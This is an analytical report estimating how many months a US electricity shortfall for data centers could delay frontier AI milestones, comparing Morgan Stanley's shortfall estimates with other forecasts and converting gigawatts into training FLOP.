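# How Many Months a US Power Shortfall Would Delay Frontier AI

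## The question and the units it is measured in

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time, run on specialized chips in data centers, which need electricity to operate. New data centers in the United States now face long waits for it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the time a new site waits for its supply "speed-to-power" and reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Forecasters expect data centers to need more power over the next few years than the grid can supply. Growth in computing has driven much of the recent progress in AI, so a shortage of electricity could delay later progress, though it is unclear by how much.

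If a developer plans a one-gigawatt (GW) site for January and the utility delivers the power in October, the power is nine months late. The question is how much later the developer's next model, and everything after it, will arrive. There is little reason to expect the answer to be nine months for either. The developer might train its next model at another site and lose no time on it, but it would still have spent nine months running fewer of the experiments that the model after next depends on.

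### Power, energy and chips

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one billion watts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, says a 1 GW site draws about as much power as a million US homes. Energy is the rate multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The site in the example forgoes at most about 6.6 TWh by opening in October.

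Forecasts use both units, and mistakes in converting between them are common. CSIS cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 20 GW over the year. A site's capacity is the most power it can draw at once, and most sites draw well below that most of the time. In a 2024 analysis of the limits on AI training, Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centers at around 40 GW, twice the average draw. Sites built for AI use more of their capacity, typically 60–80% according to more recent Epoch AI figures. This report measures shortfalls in capacity because a developer needs the capacity before it can switch on the chips.

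A figure in gigawatts can refer to the power rating of the chips, to IT power or to facility power. An Nvidia H100, which the industry uses as a yardstick, is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the server around it brings that to 1,275 watts, and switches and other computing equipment bring it to about 1,450, based on the values in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This total is IT power. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which add another 20–50%. Cooling uses a lot of power because the chips sit so close together. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips occupies about half a square meter of floor and uses over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In total, running an H100 takes about two and a half to three times its rated power.

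Companies often quote gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or facility power. OpenAI has disclosed 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this is IT power and 10% that it is facility power. The 1 GW in the example is facility power. About 0.7 GW of it reaches the computers, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power for a data center at peak operation.

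That 0.7 GW would have been more than a third of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. A year later, the same site might matter much less. OpenAI finished 2023 with 0.2 GW of capacity, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes this as tripling every year. After one more tripling, 0.7 GW would be about an eighth of the total.

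### What the computation is for

AI chips use electricity to do arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure a training run, the process that produces a model, by its total FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, and Epoch AI estimated the installation's power at 27 megawatts, or 0.027 GW. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch counts hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

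Only a small part of this compute goes to the training runs the public hears about. A developer also runs experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases. Research compute includes all of this work as well as the publicized runs. The other large use is inference, or running a finished model, mostly for customers but also inside the company. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

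Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research half goes to final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, they found that it was about 10% of some $5 billion. Two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and their shares were 12% and 23%. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's proportion held into 2025, the final runs of its released models used roughly a twentieth of the company's compute.

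This is why the example includes two questions. A developer short of power can protect a use that takes a twentieth of its fleet, so the next model may well come out on time. The developer would then have less computing capacity for experiments or for customers.

### The milestones

Measuring a delay in AI progress requires milestones that can be dated. The most common ones use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people whom it pays to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter for any given model, so a one-month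 horizon, for example, arrives later at 80% reliability than at 50%.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster. Success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who know it. A more serious limit for forecasting is that METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and many of the forecasts about power and compute concern horizons of a month of working time, about ten times as long.

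The automated coder is a milestone from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of how AI comes to automate its own development. It is an AI system that can do all the coding at an AI developer. To qualify, a system placed in a present-day company, with no human coders and 5% of the company's compute, must be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

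Transformative AI is a broader milestone. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term in a 2020 report for AI with an impact at least as big as that of the industrial revolution. No test suite can establish that AI has had such an impact, so this is the hardest milestone to assign a date to. Cotra forecast it in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. A method that reaches the same result with half the FLOP doubles effective compute without any new chips.

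### What counts as delay

Delay is how much later AI reaches a milestone with the shortfall than it would have without it. The nine months in the example measure how late a building is. Each milestone after that has its own delay, and the delays can differ.

The delay has to be measured to the same milestone, because forecasters revise what a milestone requires. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him. That brought his forecast forward for a reason unrelated to power supply. Comparing an old forecast with a new one would mix such revisions with the effect of a power shortfall, so both dates have to come from one forecasting model with one set of definitions.

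One benefit of working with differences is that people who disagree about the date could still largely agree on how far a given loss of compute would move it. As of that update, for example, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The drawback is that nobody can observe both dates. If the site opens in October, the date that would have followed from a January opening can only be estimated with a model.

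### From missing gigawatts to a later milestone

The argument that a power shortfall delays AI has four steps, and the size of the loss can change at each one. Missing gigawatts mean fewer chips in operation, which leaves a given developer with fewer FLOP. Fewer FLOP slow the improvement of algorithms, and a developer with less computation and worse algorithms reaches the next milestone later.

A forecast usually begins with a gross shortfall, which is expected data center demand minus the power from ordinary grid connections and from sites already under construction. Developers facing a long wait look for other sources, which can shrink the shortfall. For its data center in Memphis, xAI rented mobile gas generators and paid much more per unit of electricity than a large grid-connected plant would have charged. The net shortfall is what remains after on-site generation and other quick sources,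 and only this part keeps chips switched off.

Even the net shortfall may overstate the loss, because a site needs more than power. Suppose the developer in the example could have obtained chips for only half the site by January. Half of the missing gigawatt would then have gone unused anyway, and the late connection would have reduced computation by half as much as it seems to. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would be the first constraint and chip production the second. CSIS took the same view, and wrote that the largest cloud companies could not power the chips they already had. Both judgments predate 2026, and the balance between power and chips can shift within a year.

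The loss can shrink further between the country's chips and a particular developer's FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer whose site is late can therefore try to outbid other users for chips, or move its own chips from customers to research. Either option shifts the loss to other users or customers without replacing the missing computation. Contracts limit these options. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, for example, OpenAI may have no control over those chips and so be unable to move them to research.

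Algorithms are where the loss can grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. In their model, A improves through experiments, which also need compute. A shortage therefore reduces C and also slows the growth of A, which affects every later AI model. The effect on A may well be the larger one, since most progress toward general AI comes from software in most simulations of the AI Futures Model.

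The size of this effect depends on whether researchers' work can substitute for compute. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that it cannot. Compute is the only input to algorithmic progress in their main model, which they acknowledge rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. METR's paper introducing the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counts researcher time as a main input alongside compute. It therefore forecasts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and more work on algorithms partly compensates. A developer with idle chips but a full research staff would be a fair test of the two assumptions, and the result probably differs between research that needs large experiments and research that does not.

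The last step contains a feedback loop, since better models help with the research that produces their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, models the pace of progress as the research productivity of current models multiplied by research compute raised to a power, which it sets at one half. With that exponent, a developer that loses a quarter of its research compute loses only about 13% of its pace. But a shortage that delays a model also slows the research that would have used it. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses top human experts as with an automated coder.

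Under the equation, a single late site delays later milestones by fewer months than earlier ones, provided the developer's fleet of chips keeps growing. Reaching a given milestone takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. Nine months without the site leave a fixed gap in that total, which a larger fleet fills faster. The developer's capability may still fall further behind where it would have been, because progress itself has sped up, even as the delay in months gets shorter. If a shortfall instead lowers the growth rate of the whole fleet year after year, the delay in months keeps growing.

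## How much power the US may be short

Many press reports of a US power shortfall trace back to one investment bank, Morgan Stanley. Since October 2025, its analysts have issued at least six versions of an estimate for the years up to 2028. The net shortfall ranges from about 1 GW to 43 GW, depending on the version and scenario. The low and high figures would imply very different delays, so it matters how the bank calculates them.

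### How Morgan Stanley counts

In November 2025 the bank expected new data centers to need 69 GW over 2025–28. Data centers already under construction would cover 10 GW and the existing grid could connect another 15 GW, leaving a gross shortfall of 44 GW, according to 自由財經's *2028年美電力缺口需「44座核電廠」補填*, a Taiwanese news report on the bank's note. Quick sources of power would reduce the shortfall to about 13 GW, roughly a fifth of the new demand.

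The bank infers the demand from chip sales rather than from developers' requests to utilities. The anonymous newsletter writer Waggs (2026) describes the calculation in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, using a workbook the bank prepared for clients in June 2026. The analysts take the number of AI chips that manufacturers are expected to ship each year and divide it by eight to get the number of servers. They multiply that by the rated power of a Dell server, which is 8,419 watts with Nvidia's H100 chips, 11,787 with its later Blackwell chips and 14,733 with the Rubin chips that follow. Then they add 10% for storage and an allowance for cooling, and assign about 60% of the world total to the United States.

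Counting chips is useful for the question of AI progress because a power shortage would leave chips idle. But a forecast of chip sales assumes that buyers will have power for the chips. If they don't, they will stop ordering, and some of the forecast demand will disappear, along with part of the shortfall. The bank itself warned in October 2026 that customers might postpone deliveries or cancel orders, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. In the same note, it saw no risk to its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom, the two largest designers of AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with a shortage of a third of the necessary power, unless most of the shortage falls in 2028 or the chips go abroad.

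The net shortfall is also very sensitive to the demand forecast, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If demand in the November version were 10% lower, the gross shortfall would fall by about a sixth and the net shortfall by more than half.

### The quick sources of power

Morgan Stanley lists four main sources of quick power within the US. Developers can install gas turbines on their own sites, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and which the bank expects Bloom Energy to supply. They can also build beside an existing nuclear plant and take power directly from it, or convert bitcoin mines, which already have large grid connections. In November 2025 the bank counted about 20 GW of mining sites above 100 MW each and thought 10–15 GW of this could serve AI.

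The ranges for that month come from 自由財經 and from *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025). Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, an Italian article on the bank's note of 26 October 2026, gives newer figures and the bank's probability of success for each source of power. The article calls the bitcoin mines old telephone exchanges, probably by mistake, since it later lists bitcoin miners among the firms that stand to gain.

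| Quick source | November 2025 | October 2026 | Probability, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas turbines and engines | 15–20 GW | 22 GW | 90% |
| Converted bitcoin mines | 10–15 GW | 19 GW | 85% |
| Fuel cells | 5–8 GW | 6 GW | 90% |
| Sites at nuclear plants | 5–15 GW | 3 GW | 70% |

The November ranges add up to between 35 and 58 GW at face value, and the upper end would more than cover the gross shortfall of 44 GW. The published shortfall of 13 GW seems to be the bank's pessimistic case. In June 2026, according to Waggs, the bank gave nuclear sites a 75% chance and the other three sources 90%. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges by those probabilities gives about 31 GW, which is 13 GW too little. Using the midpoints instead would leave a shortfall of only 4 GW, and using the high ends would leave a surplus of 6 GW.

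This weighting treats a 90% chance of 20 GW as 18 GW, which is a sensible average but doesn't show that the sources could fail together. Scenari Economici reports that the bank considers skilled labor a tighter limit than turbine production, with enough workers in the US to install 10–20 GW of gas generation a year. Fuel cells and converted mines need electricians too, so a shortage of electricians could set back most of the sources at once, which would make the net shortfall far larger than the weighted figure.

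Developers have a strong reason to pay for these sources. Waggs cites the bank's figures, which show that a Blackwell server uses about $10,000 of electricity and loses about $40,000 in value each year. A developer that waits two years for electricity that is 30% cheaper loses about three dollars in depreciation for every dollar it saves. It would do better to pay nearly twice the usual price and start immediately. Some developers are already signing contracts on that basis. Solaris, which runs gas turbines at customers' sites, had 3.2 GW under long-term contract after a deal in late October 2026, according to the German article *Bloom Energy-Aktie vorn*.

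### A year of revisions

The first version of the estimate, in October 2025, was a gross shortfall of 36 GW. InvestorPlace's *The Crunch* (2025), a stock newsletter, broke it down into 57 GW of demand less 6 GW under construction and 15 GW of spare grid access. The gross figure rose to 44 GW a month later and to 49 GW by February 2026, with demand of 74 GW by 2028, according to Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026). Implied supply was 25 GW in both November and February, so the 5 GW increase between them came entirely from demand.

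The June 2026 workbook showed a gross shortfall of only 37.7 GW. Part of the drop is because this version covers 2026–28 and leaves out 2025. From three-year demand of 67.6 GW, the bank subtracted 15 GW of grid access and 14.85 GW of construction. The construction figure is three quarters of the 19.8 GW under way, because the bank assumed the rest would not be completed. The quick sources added 27 GW in the low case, for a net shortfall of 10.7 GW, and 36.5 GW in the middle case, for a net shortfall of 1.2 GW. The analysts thought the low case was more likely.

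An anonymous newsletter is a weak source for a bank's private workbook, but the gross figure has some support. The Motley Fool's *How Much More Power Do AI Data Centers Need Right Now?* (2026) reported that in August Michelle Weaver, a strategist at the bank, mentioned a potential shortfall of around 38 GW through 2028. Her remark does not confirm the net figure of about 11 GW.

In September, Morgan Stanley's estimate of the net shortfall jumped to 32 GW, or 34% of what developers would need through 2028. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Sees a 33-GW AI Power Shortfall* rounds this to 33 GW. On 26 October the bank raised its demand estimate from 97 to 116 GW, which produced a gross shortfall of 70 GW and a net shortfall of 43 GW, or 38 GW if developers move some of their servers to Asia. The bank's June estimate was also 38 GW, but that was the gross shortfall.

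Much of the increase between June and October comes from a change in what the bank counts. The June calculation used servers with eight chips, but Nvidia now sells its leading chips in racks of 72. Scenari Economici puts a Rubin-generation rack at about 234 kilowatts, or 3.25 kilowatts per chip, compared with about 1.8 in the June workbook. The bank blamed these rack-scale systems for the growing deficit, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. In late October it also added the growth of data centers that do not run generative AI, and equipment it had overlooked, such as storage and the networks inside a site.

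The correction for equipment is probably in the right direction. The June method allowed 1,052 watts for each H100 in a server, while Epoch AI's value is 1,275. Adding ordinary data centers is harder to justify, because a shortage that delays a bank's or retailer's servers does not directly slow AI research.

In October the bank deducted 27 GW for quick sources inside the US, the same as in its low case in June, so the whole increase in the net shortfall, from 10.7 to 43 GW, came from demand growing faster than ordinary supply. Yet the October quick sources in the table above total about 43 GW after weighting, and deducting that amount would have left a net shortfall of 27 GW. The bank may have used its low case for the headline figure again, as it seems to have done in 2025.

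The shortfall's share of new demand may be more useful than its size in gigawatts for estimating a delay. The net shortfall was 19% of new demand in November 2025, 16% in the June low case and about a third in September and October. These are shares of the power for new chips. Existing sites keep running, so the shortfall would be a smaller share of all AI computing.

The bank does not expect the gap to close after 2028. On its September numbers, the cumulative shortfall could reach 68 GW by 2029, as ANI's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* reports. The June workbook gave a gross shortfall of 121.7 GW by 2030, but this figure deserves little weight because it adds two more years of demand and no new supply, which assumes that nobody starts a data center or extends the grid after 2028.

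Two weeks after the October note, the bank expected only about 5 GW of scheduled US capacity to slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). This can be consistent with a 38 GW shortfall, because scheduled capacity includes only buildings with an opening date, while the shortfall is mostly chips that have no powered building.

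Morgan Stanley sells its research to investors in the industries it writes about, and a large shortfall is a reason to buy shares in companies such as Bloom Energy. According to Scenari Economici, the bank discloses that it owns more than 1% of nearly all the companies it recommends in the October note, including Nvidia and the turbine maker GE Vernova. It also has an energy investment banking business, and the February article quotes one of that business's heads on how much borrowing the build-out will require. The lower gross figure in June is some evidence that the bank doesn't consistently exaggerate, but nobody outside it can easily check the chip forecast that everything else depends on.

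### Estimates from other forecasters

Other forecasters mostly predict how much capacity will open, or how much electricity data centers will use, without calculating a shortfall. Their figures can still be used to check the two numbers Morgan Stanley subtracted to get its shortfall.

The closest comparison on supply is Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Developers have announced 300 GW of US data center capacity for 2027–30, and Rystad, an energy research firm, expects 121 GW of it to open in that time, including about 72 GW in 2027 and 2028. Morgan Stanley's October figures imply that about 73 GW of new US capacity will get power over 2026–28. Rystad is somewhat more optimistic, since it reaches about the same total in two years instead of three, but the two roughly agree on how much will open.

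Goldman Sachs, another bank with clients in these industries, is also fairly optimistic. It said in November 2026 that another 52 GW could come online in 2028 alone, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. If that happens, Morgan Stanley's shortfall could still occur, but only if demand for AI chips grows even faster.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects much less. Its 2026 outlook, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the capacity of all the world's data centers at 120 GW and forecasts another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. Morgan Stanley forecasts almost that much new demand in the US alone, and two years earlier. Even Rystad expects as much capacity to open in the US over 2027–30 as the IEA expects to be added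 worldwide by the end of the decade. Differences in definition could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW when the sites are complete.

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts grid power supplied to US data centers at about 64.4 GW in 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. This baseline includes power for bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines.

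Two more forecasts are expressed as shares of US electricity use. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works with the electricity industry, projects that data centers will use 9–17% by 2030, up from 4–5% now. Its low, medium and high scenarios are based on state data on operating, unfinished and announced sites, and their range is 60% higher than in the previous edition. McKinsey's August 2025 forecast, charted by the law firm White & Case (2025), rises from 5.2% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2028 and 11.7% in 2030.

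| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Figure | Gross or net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2025 | US shortfall, 2025–28 | 36 GW | Gross |
| Morgan Stanley, November 2025 | US shortfall, 2025–28 | 44 GW; 13 GW | Gross; net |
| Morgan Stanley, February 2026 | US shortfall by 2028 | 49 GW | Gross |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | US shortfall, 2026–28, AI only | 37.7 GW; 1.2–10.7 GW | Gross; net |
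| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | US shortfall, 2026–28 | 32 GW | Net |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | US shortfall, 2026–28, with ordinary data centers | 70 GW; 43 GW, or 38 GW with moves to Asia | Gross; net |
| Rystad Energy, November 2026 | New US capacity, 2027–30 | 300 GW announced; 121 GW expected | Neither |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | New US capacity in 2028 | 52 GW | Neither |
| S&P Global, May 2026 | Grid power to US data centers and crypto mines in 2025 | 64.4 GW | Neither |
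| IEA, 2026 | World capacity of all data centers | 120 GW now; 120 GW more by 2030 | Neither |
| EPRI, 2026 | Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9–17% | Neither |
| McKinsey, August 2025 | Share of US electricity in 2030 | 11.7% | Neither |

### Why the figures differ

The largest numbers come from what developers say they will build. A developer that wants one site can apply for a connection in several places and build wherever power arrives first, so several utilities may include the same project in their plans. Other applicants have land but no customer. The 179 GW between Rystad's two figures is therefore not a power shortage, because much of that planned capacity would never open even if electricity were plentiful.

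Utilities are now making speculative applications more expensive. From January 2027, Virginia will require data centers to commit for 14 years and to post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. Rystad expects such rules to discourage speculative projects more than the temporary bans on new permits that some states have considered. Announced demand could therefore fall sharply without changing how many chips get power. Morgan Stanley's method avoids this problem because it counts chip shipments, and each chip ships only once.

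Whether a forecast counts all data centers or only those for AI matters less than it used to, because AI accounts for most of the growth. On the IEA's figures, the difference is still a quarter of the capacity to be added. S&P's total also includes crypto mines. When a mine becomes an AI data center, AI computing capacity grows but the load on the grid hardly changes, so forecasts of grid load can miss one of the main ways AI developers expect to get power.

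Comparing a forecast in gigawatts with one in shares of electricity requires converting between capacity and average use. If data centers drew S&P's 64.4 GW all year, they would use 564 TWh, or about 14% of US electricity. EPRI puts the share at 4–5%. The S&P figure must therefore be closer to peak demand or contracted capacity than to average use, even allowing for the crypto mines.

The growth forecasts also differ widely under the same conversion. McKinsey forecast an increase between 2025 and 2028 equal to about 4% of US electricity, or an average of 19 GW at today's total consumption. If sites use 70% of their capacity, this is about 27 GW of new capacity. A few months later, Morgan Stanley forecast demand of 69 GW for 2025–28, but expected 25 GW from construction and the existing grid, which is close to McKinsey's figure. McKinsey may have been forecasting how much power data centers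 would be able to use, and Morgan Stanley how much their operators would want.

Growth rates can mislead in a similar way when they apply to very different totals. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that data center demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centers use only 4–5% of US electricity, so 19% growth adds a little under 1% to national demand each year, less than half of what the grid is gaining. Data centers would take up all of the grid's growth only once their share had passed about 10%, which EPRI and McKinsey both think could happen around 2030.

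A power shortage can be a shortage of generation or of grid connections, and the remedies differ. Large grid operators are worried about generation. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026) mentions projections in which supply falls short by dozens of gigawatts within ten years. Before 2028, however, connections are often the tighter limit. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, according to the IEA, and transmission work can take three to five times as long.

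Gas turbines and fuel cells on a developer's site help with both connection and supply. Converted mines and nuclear sites provide a connection but add no electricity. When a data center replaces a mine, it takes over power the mine no longer uses, but when it takes a nuclear plant's output, the plant's previous customers need another source. Morgan Stanley can fairly count nuclear sites as a gain for AI, but they don't increase the country's total supply.

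The grid's spare capacity also depends on the weather. Utilities plan for the worst days of the year, and on most other days they could serve more customers. A data center that agreed to disconnect on the worst days might therefore get its connection sooner. Morgan Stanley doubts that this will help much, Scenari Economici reports, because a winter storm can last six days and US law does not let a data center run its emergency diesel generators for that long in a planned event. But a developer could turn the chips off instead. Six days without power would lose less than 2% of a year's computing, far less than waiting several years for a connection. Customers might not accept such an outage, but most research could wait a week.

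## How many FLOP a gigawatt buys

A single formula turns a shortfall in gigawatts into a loss of computation:

training FLOP = (facility power ÷ facility watts per chip) × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

The division gives the number of chips the power can run. Peak FLOP per second is a chip's rated speed, which depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared, puts it at 30–40% for most large runs. Low utilization does not save much electricity, since AI servers still draw around 70% of their rated power on average.

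### Testing the formula on known runs

Llama 3.1 405B provides a test of the formula. It was trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Epoch AI estimates 27 megawatts for those chips, which is about 1,700 watts of facility power per chip. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the run, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

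The match is limited evidence because it relies on an assumed utilization of 40%. EPRI puts the same run at 90 days, which would imply utilization of about 31%. Both values are normal, so the test confirms that the formula is about right but doesn't determine the utilization. For xAI's Grok 3, with 100,000 H100s, a run of perhaps 120 days and 40% utilization, the formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. EPRI's estimate is roughly 4 × 10²⁶, but it may come from much the same calculation.

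The power needed per chip is also uncertain. xAI's site had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts for those 100,000 chips, or 1,500 watts each. Applying Epoch AI's newer 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power to the H100 gives about 2,030 watts. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest, and at that figure a gigawatt would run about a quarter fewer chips.

### One gigawatt for 100 days

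1 GW runs about 588,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, about 50 times as many as the Llama run used.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how Epoch estimates the computing power of data centers, says that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch knows. On paper, this doubles the FLOP that the same chips deliver with 16-bit numbers. The gain in practice may be smaller, because lower precision can reduce utilization or make training less effective.

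Developers also have better chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 3.7 million Blackwell chips with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. That works out to about 2,700 watts of facility power and a peak of about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip.

| Chips in a 1 GW site | Facility watts per chip | Number of chips | Peak FLOP per second, each | FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization | FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization |
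| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 1,700 | 588,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,700 | 588,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 2,700 | 370,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch used 30% for its Blackwell calculation, and the lower figure is probably safer for very large clusters, which are harder to use fully. A reasonable working value for 1 GW over 100 days is therefore 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 1 GW site that opens nine months late would lose about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 370 Llama runs.

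Actual sites get somewhat fewer FLOP per gigawatt than the working value. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 0.82 million on 1,037 megawatts. If we convert IT power to facility power with Epoch's default ratios and assume 30% utilization, 1 GW would give 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at Abilene and 3.4 × 10²⁷ at New Carlisle. New Carlisle's figure is lower because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which perform fewer operations per watt. These are only rough checks, since Epoch often infers the number of chips at a site from its power. Its estimates for a single site can also differ. For xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the same page gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents and Epoch's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million.

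### How fast chips improve

A gigawatt yields more FLOP with every generation of chips, and most estimates put the increase at 26% to 40% a year. According to EPRI, the lower figure comes from 47 chips used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. The higher one comes from nine of the most widely used AI chips since 2019. The larger sample is statistically more reliable, but the smaller one is closer to what frontier developers buy. Nvidia's B200, the current Blackwell chip, does about 60% more computation per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, which came out just over a year earlier.

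Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) also gives efficiency growth of 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. Epoch AI's original analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), gives a doubling time of two years, which matches 40%.

Chips will probably not reach the physical limits of energy efficiency before 2030. A 2023 analysis that EPRI cites estimated that processors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. At 30% a year, even a 50-fold gain would take 15 years. Eliminating all cooling overhead and electrical losses would help less, saving Google about 9% of its power and less efficient operators about 20%. Utilization has shown no clear trend.

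Lower precision has also brought gains, but these are nearly exhausted. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training gives a one-time gain, and most frontier developers seem to have already made the switch.

Manufacturers' claims are far higher. Axios reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation, and that Nvidia expects its next generation, Rubin, to deliver up to ten times as much as Blackwell. Such figures usually describe inference on favorable workloads. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, for example, is largely about serving models cheaply. For large training runs, EPRI recommends comparing peak performance, and by that measure Blackwell's gain was 1.6-fold.

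Multiplying the Blackwell row of the table by ten would therefore give the wrong figure for Rubin. If Rubin improves on a chip from two years earlier by 26–40% a year, 1 GW would give 0.8–1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. The inference claims still matter, because if new chips serve customers with much less power, developers can move some of the saved power to research.

### The 2024 projection: 6 GW for one run

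Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used the formula in reverse to estimate how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need. Training compute for frontier models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so six more years of growth from the Llama run would produce a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as large.

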